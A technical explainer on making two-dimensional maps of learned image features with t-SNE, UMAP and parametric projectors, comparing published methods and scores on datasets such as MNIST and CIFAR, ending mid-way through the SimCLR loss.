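# Two-dimensional maps of learned image features: what they reveal about clusters, outliers and dataset artefacts

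## From images to learned features to a map

A two-dimensional map of image features is a scatterplot in which each point is one image, laid out so that images a neural network represents in similar ways lie near each other. Researchers use these maps to survey collections too large to look through one by one, and to find out how a trained network has organised them. Making a map usually takes two steps. First, a network called the encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand long, called a feature vector or representation. A second procedure then gives each vector a position on the plane, keeping nearby vectors close together as far as possible. Researchers also call the result a 2D embedding or a projection.

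People inspect these maps to learn which images the model treats as alike. If two photographs lie side by side, and the projection to two dimensions has preserved the relationship between them, their feature vectors are similar, and whatever the network computes from those vectors will tend to be similar too. The essay *Visualizing Representations* also suggests using the maps to understand the data, because raw data are often too tangled to make sense of on a plane, while the later layers of a network give a simpler picture. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of the field by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), compares the maps to microscopes and telescopes, and treats them as a source of hypotheses that researchers then have to test by other means.

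### Why raw pixels are not enough

CIFAR-10 is a research collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, including ships, horses and trucks. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a computer stores the image as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. These numbers already form a vector, so in principle one could do without the encoder. The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers, and any mapping method can use it.

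Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure for photographs because it compares only values at the same place in the frame. Shifting a horse a few pixels to the left changes the values all along its outline. If a horse and a car are photographed against equally dark backgrounds, most of the values agree.

A common measure of this problem is kNN accuracy. For each test image, the k nearest images with known labels vote on its label, and the kNN accuracy is the share of test images for which the winning label is correct. If k is 5 and the neighbors of a cat image are labelled cat, dog, cat, cat and deer, the prediction is "cat", which is correct. Random guessing would score about 10% with ten equally common classes and 1% with a hundred. Since the vote needs only distances, the same score can be computed for pixels, feature vectors and map positions, and comparing the results can show at which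 step information was lost. However, the score reflects only the distinctions that the labels make, so a map that split one class into several sensible groups would score no higher than one that left the class as a single blob.

Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2022), in *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning*, applied t-SNE, the mapping method explained below, to the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes. The kNN accuracy on the maps was 33% for CIFAR-10 and 13% for CIFAR-100. In the original 3,072-dimensional pixel space it was 33% and 15%, so reducing the data to two dimensions barely lowered the accuracy. It was low on the maps because nearest neighbors in pixel space often belong to different classes, and t-SNE preserves those neighbors. Böhm and colleagues point out that switching to a related mapping method does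 not help, because these methods all start from the same neighbors.

Pixels do work for some images. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, the paper that introduced the method, mapped 6,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and got ten almost cleanly separated groups. In a version that used all 60,000 digits to compute the similarities, classifying each digit by its nearest neighbor gave an error rate of 5.13% on the map, against 5.75% on the 784 original pixel values. MNIST digits are centred, of one size and on an empty background, so position in the frame means nearly the same thing in every image. Pixels worked less well for the faces in the same paper. Some people's ten portraits split into two clusters, usually because of a difference in head direction, expression or glasses. In a set of photographs of rotating objects, four toy cars lined up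 by viewing angle, so that one car lay close to the other cars at the same angle. Even with these tidy studio pictures, the maps grouped images partly by pose instead of identity.

### What the encoder contributes

An encoder passes an image's pixel values through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The feature vector is the set of values at one chosen layer, usually a late one. The choice of layer matters a good deal, as one of the earliest maps of this kind showed. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They then ran t-SNE on validation images, which the network had not trained on, and coloured the points by broader headings such as indoor and outdoor scenes. Features from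 the first pooling layer showed no clear grouping by meaning. Features from the second-to-last hidden layer did, although the network had not been trained on the broader headings, and the grouping held up on a separate collection of scene photographs. These groupings were judged by eye from the coloured plots. In a firmer test that did not use a map, a simple classifier on the late features reached 86.9% accuracy on another object collection, against 84.3% for the best earlier method, which combined five hand-designed kinds of feature.

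Later authors tend to cite an early example from 2014, Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*. Karpathy took 50,000 ImageNet validation images, extracted 4,096 numbers for each from a late layer, and ran a fast variant of t-SNE. He then printed the photographs at their map positions, so viewers could see which images were neighbours without labels or colours. One version arranges the pictures in a grid and draws the borders between adjacent ones in bright red where their full 4,096-number vectors are far apart and in black where they are close. The red borders mark places where the map puts unrelated images side by side. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind made a similar map for a network that had learned to play Atari games, using game screens instead of photographs.

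Each of these networks was trained on a fixed task, which determines what information its features retain. Three kinds of encoder are commonly used, and they produce different maps of the same photographs.

Training a classifier on labelled images rewards features that tell the classes apart and gives little reason to keep differences within a class. Böhm and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (with 92.8% and 72.4% accuracy on test images) and mapped their features. They found little structure inside the classes and judged such maps useless for exploring a dataset, since they mostly reproduce the labels used in training. Such a map may still be the right choice for inspecting the classifier itself. By contrast, networks trained on a different collection, ImageNet, and applied to CIFAR images without further training quickly gave maps with good kNN accuracy, though the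 groups overlapped more than on Böhm and colleagues' own maps.

A self-supervised encoder learns without labels. SimCLR, a contrastive learning method from 2020, makes two random variants of each image by cropping, flipping and similar changes (augmentations). It trains the network to give both variants nearly the same vector and to push the vectors of other images away. The features then tend to discard whatever the augmentations change and keep the rest, including distinctions that no labeller recorded. Böhm and colleagues ran t-SNE on SimCLR features with the same software and default settings as on the raw pixels. The map's kNN accuracy rose from 33% to 91% for CIFAR-10 and from 13% to 57% for CIFAR-100. Only the input to t-SNE had changed, so the whole gain came from the encoder.

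An image-text encoder learns from images paired with captions. Training pulls each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the standard example. A photograph and a pencil drawing of a guitar can end up close together because people would describe them in similar words. The features are less likely to capture details that captions seldom mention.

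### How t-SNE places the points

By this stage the photograph has become a feature vector, and it still needs a position. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) is one of the two most widely used methods for finding one, and the other, UMAP, is a close relative. Write $x_i$ for the feature vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ for its position on the map. t-SNE first converts distances between feature vectors into probabilities, called affinities. It centres a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ on image $i$ and computes how likely $i$ would be to pick $j$ as its neighbor if it picked in proportion to the height of the curve:

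$$p_{j|i} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} g_{ik}}, \qquad g_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2 / (2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the Euclidean distance between the feature vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, and $g_{ij}$ is the height of the curve at image $j$. The width differs from image to image. The user sets one number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives every image that perplexity, defined as

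$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbors. An image that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of exactly 30. One that gives a half to its closest neighbor and a quarter to each of two more has an entropy of 1.5 bits and a perplexity of about 2.8, a little under three because the shares are unequal. In a dense region a narrow curve is enough to reach the set value, and in a sparse region the curve has to be wide. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range, and most programs default to 30.

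The two directions need not agree: $j$ may be among the closest neighbors of $i$ while $i$ is far down the list for $j$. t-SNE averages them into a single affinity per pair, with $n$ the number of images:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The averaging also ensures that an image far from everything else keeps a noticeable total affinity, and so some influence over where its point goes. Current programs save time by considering only each image's nearest neighbors, three times the perplexity in number, and setting all other affinities to zero. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) gave equal affinity to every pair in which one image was among the other's 15 nearest neighbors, and zero to the rest, and the map of MNIST came out almost identical. The layout therefore depends mainly on which images are neighbors, and hardly at all on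 how near they are.

The map has affinities of its own, which t-SNE computes from the positions:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq l} w_{kl}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}$$

The function $w$ is the output kernel. It comes from Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom (the "t" in t-SNE) and has heavy tails, meaning that it falls off much more slowly with distance than a bell curve does. The earlier method, SNE, used a bell curve here as well, and its maps had what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc on a plane multiplies its area by four. An image can therefore have far more images at a moderate distance in feature space than the plane has room for at the corresponding distance. In SNE these images had to lie too far out, each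 pulled slightly inward, and the combined pull pushed the clusters together in the middle.

A heavy tail relieves this by allowing moderately dissimilar pairs to be placed far apart without penalty. Before normalisation, a similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a map distance of about 0.33 under both the bell curve $\exp(-d^2)$ and the heavy-tailed t kernel. A similarity of 0.01 corresponds to about 2.1 under the bell curve and nearly 10 under the t kernel. Close pairs therefore stay about as close as before while the rest of the map spreads out, which opens gaps between the clusters.

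The program then moves the points until the affinities on the map match those of the features as well as possible. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each term is weighted by $p_{ij}$, so the penalty is large for placing two true neighbours far apart but small for placing two unrelated images close together. The $p_{ij}$ of unrelated images is close to zero, and the only penalty comes from the probability wasted on them. t-SNE therefore favours local structure, and a close pair on the map is a little less trustworthy than one would like.

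The direction in which each point moves follows from the gradient of this cost:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)\, w_{ij}$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton describe it as a set of springs. Where $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$, the two points are too far apart for their similarity and the spring pulls them together; where it falls short, the spring pushes. Böhm and colleagues separate the two effects by rewriting the cost. Without its constant part it becomes

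$$-\sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \log w_{ij} \; + \; \log \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

The first term falls when points with a high affinity move closer together, so it attracts only neighbors. The second falls when any two points move apart, so it repels every point from every other. Without this repulsion, the map would collapse to a single point. Clusters form where many images are neighbors of each other and the attraction between them outweighs the repulsion.

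The points start from a small random cloud, or from a simple linear projection of the data, and move in several hundred small steps. During the first steps the program multiplies the attraction by a constant, 12 in current versions. This pulls the points into tight clumps with empty space around them, so the clumps can still move past one another into a better arrangement. The cost has many local minima, so a different start can produce a different layout. Even a map that fits the affinities well may misrepresent the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the strength of the clusters in the original data cannot always be inferred from the map.

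### How UMAP differs

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives its method from topology and Riemannian geometry, but the program computes a weighted graph of neighbours and lays it out, much as t-SNE does. The user sets the number of neighbours directly (15 by default) instead of a perplexity. A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly points may pack on the map, and UMAP's inventors regard it as essentially aesthetic. UMAP treats each pair of points separately, as a link with a strength between 0 and 1, rather than turning similarities into probabilities that sum to one over all pairs. It then minimises the cross-entropy between the link strengths in feature space and those on the map. This removes the sum over all pairs that makes t-SNE slow, and it allows a shortcut called negative sampling. For each pull along a link, the program applies a push from only a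 few randomly chosen points, five by default. UMAP maps usually show more compact clusters with more white space between them, and Böhm and colleagues traced this difference to negative sampling, which sharply weakens the effective repulsion. Replacing UMAP's link strengths with 0s and 1s barely changed its maps, whereas multiplying t-SNE's attraction by about four produced something close to a UMAP map of MNIST.

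### Parametric and non-parametric maps

The encoder can compute a feature vector for a new photograph after the map is finished, but standard t-SNE cannot add that photograph to the map. The method is non-parametric, meaning that it adjusts the coordinates of a fixed set of points without learning a function from feature vectors to map positions. Rerunning t-SNE with the new image included will place it, but may also rearrange all the other points, making the two maps hard to compare.

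A parametric map is made by a projector, a function with adjustable parameters that takes a feature vector (or the image itself) and returns two coordinates. Once training has set the parameters, the function accepts any image, including out-of-sample images, which were not used to build the map. The oldest example, principal component analysis, projects the vectors onto the two directions along which they vary most. It is linear, and two directions often capture too little of the variation. When de Bodt and colleagues applied it to 485,900 paragraphs of Wikipedia text, each a vector of 768 numbers from a language model, the first two components captured less than 7% of the variance and the plot was a blur. t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same data both showed clusters that matched recognisable topics.

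A neural network trained on a loss borrowed from t-SNE or UMAP can be a more flexible projector. It can also include the encoder, so that a single network maps pixels to two-dimensional coordinates. t-SimCNE, which Böhm and colleagues introduced in 2022, works this way and reached 89% kNN accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100. These scores are slightly below those of t-SNE on SimCLR features, but t-SimCNE can place new images on an existing map.

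## Training a network to place features on a map

A projector for precomputed features is usually a small network, often with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. If the feature vector has 512 numbers, the network has about 72,000 adjustable weights. Non-parametric t-SNE on 60,000 images adjusts 120,000 numbers, two per image, and can move one point without moving the others. A network can't move points independently because all images share its weights. It also places two images with nearly the same features close together, unless the function it has learned is very steep between them.

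The training cost can stay the same. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, so that $y_i = f_\theta(x_i)$. The chain rule then converts forces on points into changes of weights:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}$$

The last factor comes from the force that t-SNE or UMAP would apply to point $i$ directly. The program sums these forces over the images and adjusts the weights accordingly. If two images have similar features but the loss pulls their points in opposite directions, their contributions to the sum largely cancel.

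### Parametric t-SNE

A non-parametric program stores the map position of every image and can quickly approximate the sum over all pairs in the t-SNE cost. With a network, each weight update moves every image on the map, so computing the exact sum would require passing the whole collection through the network at each step.

Van der Maaten (2009), in *Learning a Parametric Embedding by Preserving Local Structure*, trained a network on the t-SNE cost. He first pretrained it as a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, a technique used at the time to find reasonable starting weights. To avoid computing the normalising sum over the whole collection, he split the collection into large batches, for instance of 5,000 points, as *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner, 2020) explains. Each batch has its own affinities $p_{ij}$ and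 its own normalising sum, and keeps both throughout training. Training minimises the KL divergence batch by batch and produces a single function that can place any further feature vector on the map.

However, the loss function leaves out relationships between images in different batches. With 60,000 images split at random into twelve batches, an image shares its batch with only one or two of its 15 nearest neighbors on average. The program replaces the missing neighbors with the nearest images in the batch, so it chooses each image's neighbors from only a twelfth of the collection.

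### Parametric UMAP

UMAP lends itself better to this kind of training because its cost has no sum over all pairs. Sainburg and colleagues kept the first half of UMAP, the graph of neighbors, and replaced only the second half, the layout. The program starts by finding each image's nearest neighbors in the whole collection and giving each link a strength

$$p_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

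where $\rho_i$ is the distance from image $i$ to its closest neighbor and $\sigma_i$ adapts to how far away the other neighbors are. The closest neighbor therefore always gets a strength of 1, however isolated the image. The strengths in the two directions combine as the probability that at least one of two independent links exists:

$$p_{ij} = p_{j|i} + p_{i|j} - p_{j|i}\,p_{i|j}$$

Strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, give 0.86.

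Training starts once the graph is built. At each step the program draws a batch of links, passes the linked images through the network, and computes a pull between linked images and a push between randomly chosen ones. It then adjusts the network's weights. A batch could in principle be a single link, and because the graph covers the whole collection, no neighbors are lost at batch boundaries. After training, the graph is no longer needed, and placing a new image takes one pass through the network.

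Sainburg and colleagues compared parametric UMAP with non-parametric UMAP and t-SNE on image benchmarks, cells from the mouse retina and recordings of birdsong. They also ran a version of UMAP that shared the new code but adjusted positions directly, so that differences between programs would not be mistaken for effects of the network. They concluded that parametric UMAP performs comparably to the original. Training can also include other objectives, such as classifying labelled images or preserving large-scale distances.

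### scvis and the autoencoder

An autoencoder pairs a projector with a decoder, a second network trained to rebuild the original vector from the two map coordinates. Good reconstruction requires the coordinates to carry as much information as possible, but the map may still be hard to read. Cheret, Létourneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* that training with a reconstruction loss alone can place two similar inputs on opposite sides of the map, where a viewer would take them for unrelated.

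scvis, which Ding, Condon and Shah published in 2018 for data on gene activity in single cells, deals with this by adding a t-SNE objective to a variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder the projector returns a small bell curve on the plane, described by a mean and a spread, instead of a point. Training draws a random position from that curve and asks the decoder to rebuild the input from it. A further term keeps the curves close to one standard bell curve at the centre. Together, reconstruction and this term form the usual training objective, the evidence lower bound. The t-SNE term then penalises layouts in which neighbors in the data end up far apart. After training, the mean serves as the image's position. Researchers have since used scvis on image features to look for groups on which a classifier fails.

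### How the losses treat images that are not neighbors

All these methods pull neighbors together in much the same way, and differ more in how they push other images apart. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, put the options in a common form. For each pair of neighbors $i$ and $j$, the program draws $m$ negative samples $k_1, \dots, k_m$, which are other images chosen at random. With $w_{ij} = 1/(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)$ as before, the InfoNCE loss for the pair is

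$$\ell_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + \sum_{c=1}^{m} w_{ik_c}}$$

The fraction is the probability of correctly picking the true neighbor of $i$ from $m + 1$ candidates. The loss depends only on the ratios between similarities, so halving every similarity would leave it unchanged. Damrich and colleagues used this loss to approximate t-SNE and named the result InfoNC-t-SNE. SimCLR trains its features with a loss from the same family.

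Negative sampling asks $m + 1$ separate yes-or-no questions instead:

$$\ell_{\text{NEG}} = -\log \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + 1} - \sum_{c=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{w_{ik_c} + 1}$$

Each similarity now competes with the constant 1, whatever the other candidates are doing. Damrich and colleagues call this method Neg-t-SNE. They also proved that UMAP uses the same loss with $1/d^2$ in place of $w$, where $d$ is the distance on the map. Substituting it gives

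$$\ell_{\text{UMAP}} = -\log w_{ij} - \sum_{c=1}^{m} \log (1 - w_{ik_c})$$

Differentiating each loss with respect to $\log w_{ik}$ shows how hard it pushes on one non-neighbor $k$. InfoNCE gives $w_{ik}$ divided by the sum in the denominator, negative sampling gives $1/(2 + d^2)$ and UMAP gives $1/d^2$. To get the actual force on the point, one multiplies by a factor that depends only on $d$ and is the same for all three. Some worked values with five negative samples:

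| Position on the map | InfoNCE | Negative sampling | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor at distance 0.5, one non-neighbor at 1, the other four at 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Neighbor at distance 0.5, all five non-neighbors at 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Neighbor at distance 2, all five non-neighbors at 10 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The values are for one non-neighbor, the nearest where the distances differ. In the crowded case (middle row), InfoNCE divides its push among the nearby non-neighbors, and the total can never exceed 1. The other two losses push each one as hard as if it were alone. When the map is already well spread out (bottom row), InfoNCE pushes about four times as hard as the others because its denominator is small.

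The bottom row also helps explain why UMAP's clusters are tighter than t-SNE's. Damrich and colleagues proved that negative sampling behaves like a normalised method whose normalising constant is fixed at the number of pairs divided by $m$. For the 70,000 images of MNIST, that is about 490 million. The corresponding sum in t-SNE is usually 50 to 100 times the number of images, here 3.5 to 7 million. To match the larger constant, neighbours have to move much closer together. The proof assumes that the map can reproduce the neighbour probabilities exactly, which no real map can do, but their experiments were consistent with the result. When they lowered the constant to t-SNE's value, the MNIST map looked like t-SNE's, and at the default value it looked like UMAP's.

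The repulsion between two points in UMAP grows without limit as they approach each other, which makes training unstable. Unless the step size shrank to zero over the run, some points shot out of their clusters and the clusters turned fuzzy. Neg-t-SNE gave nearly the same map whether or not the step size shrank. Parametric UMAP was unstable in the same way as UMAP, so its developers changed its similarity function to $w$. For InfoNCE, the number of negative samples also matters. With five, the MNIST map differed visibly from t-SNE's, and with 500 it was much closer to t-SNE's.

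### What a network does to the map

Damrich and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on each of their losses and judged the resulting maps of MNIST "qualitatively similar" to the non-parametric ones. Huang, Wang and Rudin (2024) looked more closely in *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction* and disagreed. They tested InfoNC-t-SNE, UMAP, NCVis and PaCMAP. NCVis approximates t-SNE with a relative of the InfoNCE loss. PaCMAP, from 2021, uses simple fractions of map distances, which Huang and colleagues showed to be a generalised form of negative sampling. They ran each method without a network, then with projectors of zero (a linear function), one, two and three hidden layers, with 100 neurons per layer.

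On MNIST, the non-parametric versions separated the ten digits fairly well. The parametric versions kept the broad arrangement but packed the digits closely together, with indistinct borders. With one or two hidden layers, UMAP and PaCMAP already grouped similar digits, while InfoNC-t-SNE and NCVis still struggled. Using more than three layers hardly helped. Changing the number of neighbors in the graph also made little difference, except that using 60 neighbors distorted the InfoNC-t-SNE map.

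Colour hides some of this damage. When each digit has its own colour, a viewer can still tell a 3 from an 8 where their clusters touch. Without labels to set the colours, the same map would show one large mass.

To measure the blurring, Huang and colleagues took the images of 3s and 8s and compared the average distance on the map between random pairs with the average distance between pairs among each other's ten nearest neighbors. The ratio of the first distance to the second was smaller in every parametric version than in its non-parametric counterpart. They conclude that the parametric methods repel non-neighbors too weakly. In the InfoNCE loss and its relative, the repulsion on each negative sample depends on all the others, and earlier theoretical work on contrastive learning had found that this can shrink the gradient. Under negative sampling, the repulsion on a close pair stays large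 regardless of the rest of the batch.

Their scores for the parametric methods, averaged over ten runs, support only part of this explanation. The table uses kNN accuracy with ten neighbors. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing, and COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The second-to-last column gives the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbors in the data that are still among its 30 nearest on the map. The last column gives the rank correlation between the distances separating class centres before and after projection.

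| Parametric method | kNN accuracy, MNIST | kNN accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | kNN accuracy, COIL-100 | Neighbors kept, MNIST | Correlation of class distances, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNC-t-SNE | 83.0% | 71.4% | no valid map | 5.5% | 0.697 |
| NCVis | 82.9% | 62.6% | no valid map | 3.8% | 0.663 |
| Neg-t-SNE | 86.2% | 71.4% | no valid map | 7.1% | 0.705 |
| UMAP | 96.5% | 73.3% | 14.5% | 8.4% | 0.707 |
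| PaCMAP | 96.8% | 74.4% | 89.6% | 9.0% | 0.784 |
| ParamRepulsor | 96.9% | 77.8% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 0.732 |

Neg-t-SNE uses negative sampling, so on this account it should do about as well as UMAP. But on MNIST it scored 86.2%, much closer to the InfoNCE method's score than to UMAP's 96.5%. InfoNC-t-SNE, NCVis and Neg-t-SNE are all available in the package that Damrich and colleagues released. Huang and colleagues ran each method with its program's suggested settings, and they mention that InfoNC-t-SNE trains for fewer passes over the data and ends up under-optimised. Short training could explain some of the gap they attribute to the loss.

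The column of kept neighbors gives reason for caution when reading such a map closely. On MNIST, even the best method kept only about 3 of an image's 30 nearest neighbors, although it classified 97% of the digits correctly from their map neighbors. A 4 lands among other 4s, but mostly not among those most like it. Some of this loss comes from squeezing the data into two dimensions and would occur without a network. Huang and colleagues' tables compare only parametric methods, so they do not show how much the network adds to the loss. The image inputs were also raw pixels. Vectors from a good encoder already separate the classes, so the loss may be smaller for them.

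### ParamRepulsor

Huang and colleagues developed ParamRepulsor to address the weak repulsion. It adds hard negatives to a parametric version of PaCMAP. These are pairs that should lie far apart but that the projector tends to put close together. Random sampling rarely finds them, since most random pairs are already far apart. Contrastive learning often uses labels to find them, which isn't possible when the map is meant for exploring unlabelled data.

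ParamRepulsor draws six random images for each image $i$ and takes the second closest to it in the original space, a "mid-near" point. The original PaCMAP uses such points to pull the map into shape. ParamRepulsor pushes them away. With $D = 1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2$, its loss is, up to a constant,

$$w_{NB} \sum_{\text{neighbors}} \frac{D}{D + 10} \; + \; w_{MN} \sum_{\text{mid-near}} \frac{1}{D + 1} \; + \; w_{FP} \sum_{\text{random}} \frac{1}{D + 1}$$

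where the three weights $w_{NB}$, $w_{MN}$ and $w_{FP}$ set the balance. Among the 3s and 8s, mid-near pairs did lie closer together on the maps than random pairs, so they produce larger corrections where the border is blurred.

Taking the second closest image instead of the closest guards against pushing true neighbors apart. For a mid-near point to be one of the ten nearest neighbors, at least two of the six random draws must be among those ten. The probability is about $1350/n^2$ for $n$ images, or one in 3.6 million on MNIST, compared with one in 7,000 for a single random draw. But this calculation only counts pushing away one of the ten nearest neighbors as a mistake. Two images of the same digit that are outside each other's ten nearest neighbors still get pushed apart.

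In Huang and colleagues' comparison, ParamRepulsor was the only parametric method to separate the MNIST digits with clear borders, and raising the weight on the mid-near pairs in steps widened the gaps. It had the best kNN accuracy on most of the 14 datasets and kept the most neighbors on ten, but its margin over parametric PaCMAP is often small (0.1 percentage points on MNIST and 3.4 on Fashion-MNIST). On a collection of newsgroup posts, parametric UMAP did better than ParamRepulsor, with 50.5% against 46.0%.

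Huang and colleagues say that the stronger repulsion does not harm the global layout, but their scores are less clear-cut. The correlation of class distances was lower for ParamRepulsor than for parametric PaCMAP on eight of the 14 datasets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and all four collections of single-cell data. The largest drop, from 0.832 to 0.686, was on the newsgroup posts. A lower correlation may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know which groups are present, but it matters for reading the distances between them. In speed, ParamRepulsor fell between InfoNC-t-SNE and parametric UMAP, which failed to finish a dataset of two million cells within six hours.

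### Copying a finished layout

One can also leave the neighbor losses out of the network's training altogether. The analyst first makes a map with ordinary t-SNE or UMAP, and then trains a network to predict each image's position on it. This is plain regression: feature vectors go in, the finished coordinates serve as targets, and training minimises the squared error

$$\sum_i \| f_\theta(x_i) - y_i \|^2$$

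The method works for any layout, but it also reproduces that layout's mistakes. Training with squared error causes another problem where the layout is not smooth. If t-SNE splits nearly identical images between two clusters, the prediction with the smallest expected error is the average of their positions, which can lie in the empty space between the clusters.

In *Evaluating Autoencoders for Parametric and Invertible Multidimensional Projections*, Dennig, Geyer and colleagues (2025) compared three networks for copying t-SNE layouts: a plain feed-forward projector, a standard autoencoder and a variational autoencoder. Each autoencoder's loss had an extra term that tied its two coordinates to the t-SNE positions. They trained each network ten times on 80% of the data and measured its squared error on the remaining 20%, after rescaling the layout to unit standard deviation along each axis.

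| Data | Feed-forward projector | Standard autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings (180 points in three dimensions) | 0.119 | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Smartphone motion sensors | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| MNIST | 0.039 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

The plain feed-forward projector was the most accurate on every dataset except the tiny Rings set. An error of 0.039 means that points typically miss their target positions by very roughly a fifth of the layout's standard deviation, which is enough to move a point out of a small cluster. On Fashion-MNIST, the feed-forward map looked much like the original, while the standard autoencoder produced clumps and strings, and the variational autoencoder produced slightly fuzzy classes.

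One advantage of autoencoders is that their decoder can generate an input for any position on the map, including empty ones. Dennig and colleagues measured how abruptly the generated input changes from one pixel of the map to the next. On the three larger datasets, the variational autoencoder gave the smoothest transitions but the least accurate reconstructions. Users can adjust the balance between smoothness and accuracy by changing a weight in its loss.

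Cheret and colleagues copy distances instead of coordinates. Their manifold-matching autoencoder takes a batch of $b$ inputs and minimises

$$\frac{1}{b} \sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 \; + \; \lambda\, \frac{1}{b^2} \sum_{i,j} \big( \|y_i - y_j\| - \|r_i - r_j\| \big)^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the decoder's reconstruction, $r_i$ is the position of input $i$ in a reference layout and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the matching. A rotated or mirrored copy of the layout satisfies the second term equally well. The reference can also have more than two dimensions, which regression onto coordinates rules out.

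Cheret and colleagues tested the copying on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two sets of single-cell data, with reference layouts from PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and two other methods, Isomap and PHATE. They trained on 85% of each dataset and scored the result by the correlation between distances on the copy and distances on the reference. On the training points it was at least 0.997 throughout. For the held-out 15%, they compared each point's distances to all the others:

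| Reference layout | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Blood cells (PBMC3k) | Developing blood cells (Paul15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| t-SNE | 0.975 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.984 |
| UMAP | 0.978 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Isomap | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| PHATE | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.989 |

t-SNE was the hardest layout to extend, which makes sense given how sharply it can separate images with similar features.

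These scores may overstate how well the network places new images. Cheret and colleagues computed each reference layout on the full dataset, so the held-out points had already helped shape the map, as a truly new image would not have. The test by Dennig and colleagues has the same limitation, because t-SNE gives target positions only for points included in its run. A stricter test would build the layout from the training images alone, then check whether the network places new images near their feature-space neighbors on the map.

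A correlation over all distances also mostly reflects the large ones. If a new image lands in the right cluster but among the wrong neighbors, its distances to the other clusters hardly change and the correlation stays high. A value of 0.975 is therefore compatible with the loss of local detail that Huang and colleagues describe. Cheret and colleagues did not compare their copies with parametric t-SNE or parametric UMAP, so it is still unclear which method places new images better.

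A close copy also isn't evidence that the target layout was right. In a separate demonstration, Cheret and colleagues drew target layouts by hand, using the MNIST digit labels to arrange the ten classes along a line, around a circle and in the pattern of a calculator keypad. With strong matching, the network reproduced these layouts too.

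## Training the map directly on images

The projectors described so far learn from a list of nearest neighbors computed before training, or from a layout built on such a list. For photographs compared pixel by pixel, the list is mostly wrong, and no projector can correct it. t-SimCNE, which Böhm and colleagues designed for image collections, does not use the list. It trains a single network to turn pixels into map coordinates, using matched pairs made by altering each image at random, a method taken from SimCLR.

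### From SimCLR to a loss on the plane

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR. Each training step starts with a batch of $b$ images and makes two random variants of each, called views. Besides cropping and flipping, the program shifts the colours and sometimes removes them. All $2b$ views pass through the encoder and then through a small extra network, the projection head, which returns a vector $z$ of 128 numbers. SimCLR compares two such vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

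$$\text{sim}(z_i, z_j) = \frac{z_i^\top z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and -1 when they point in opposite directions. If $i$ and $j$ are the two views of one photograph, their loss is

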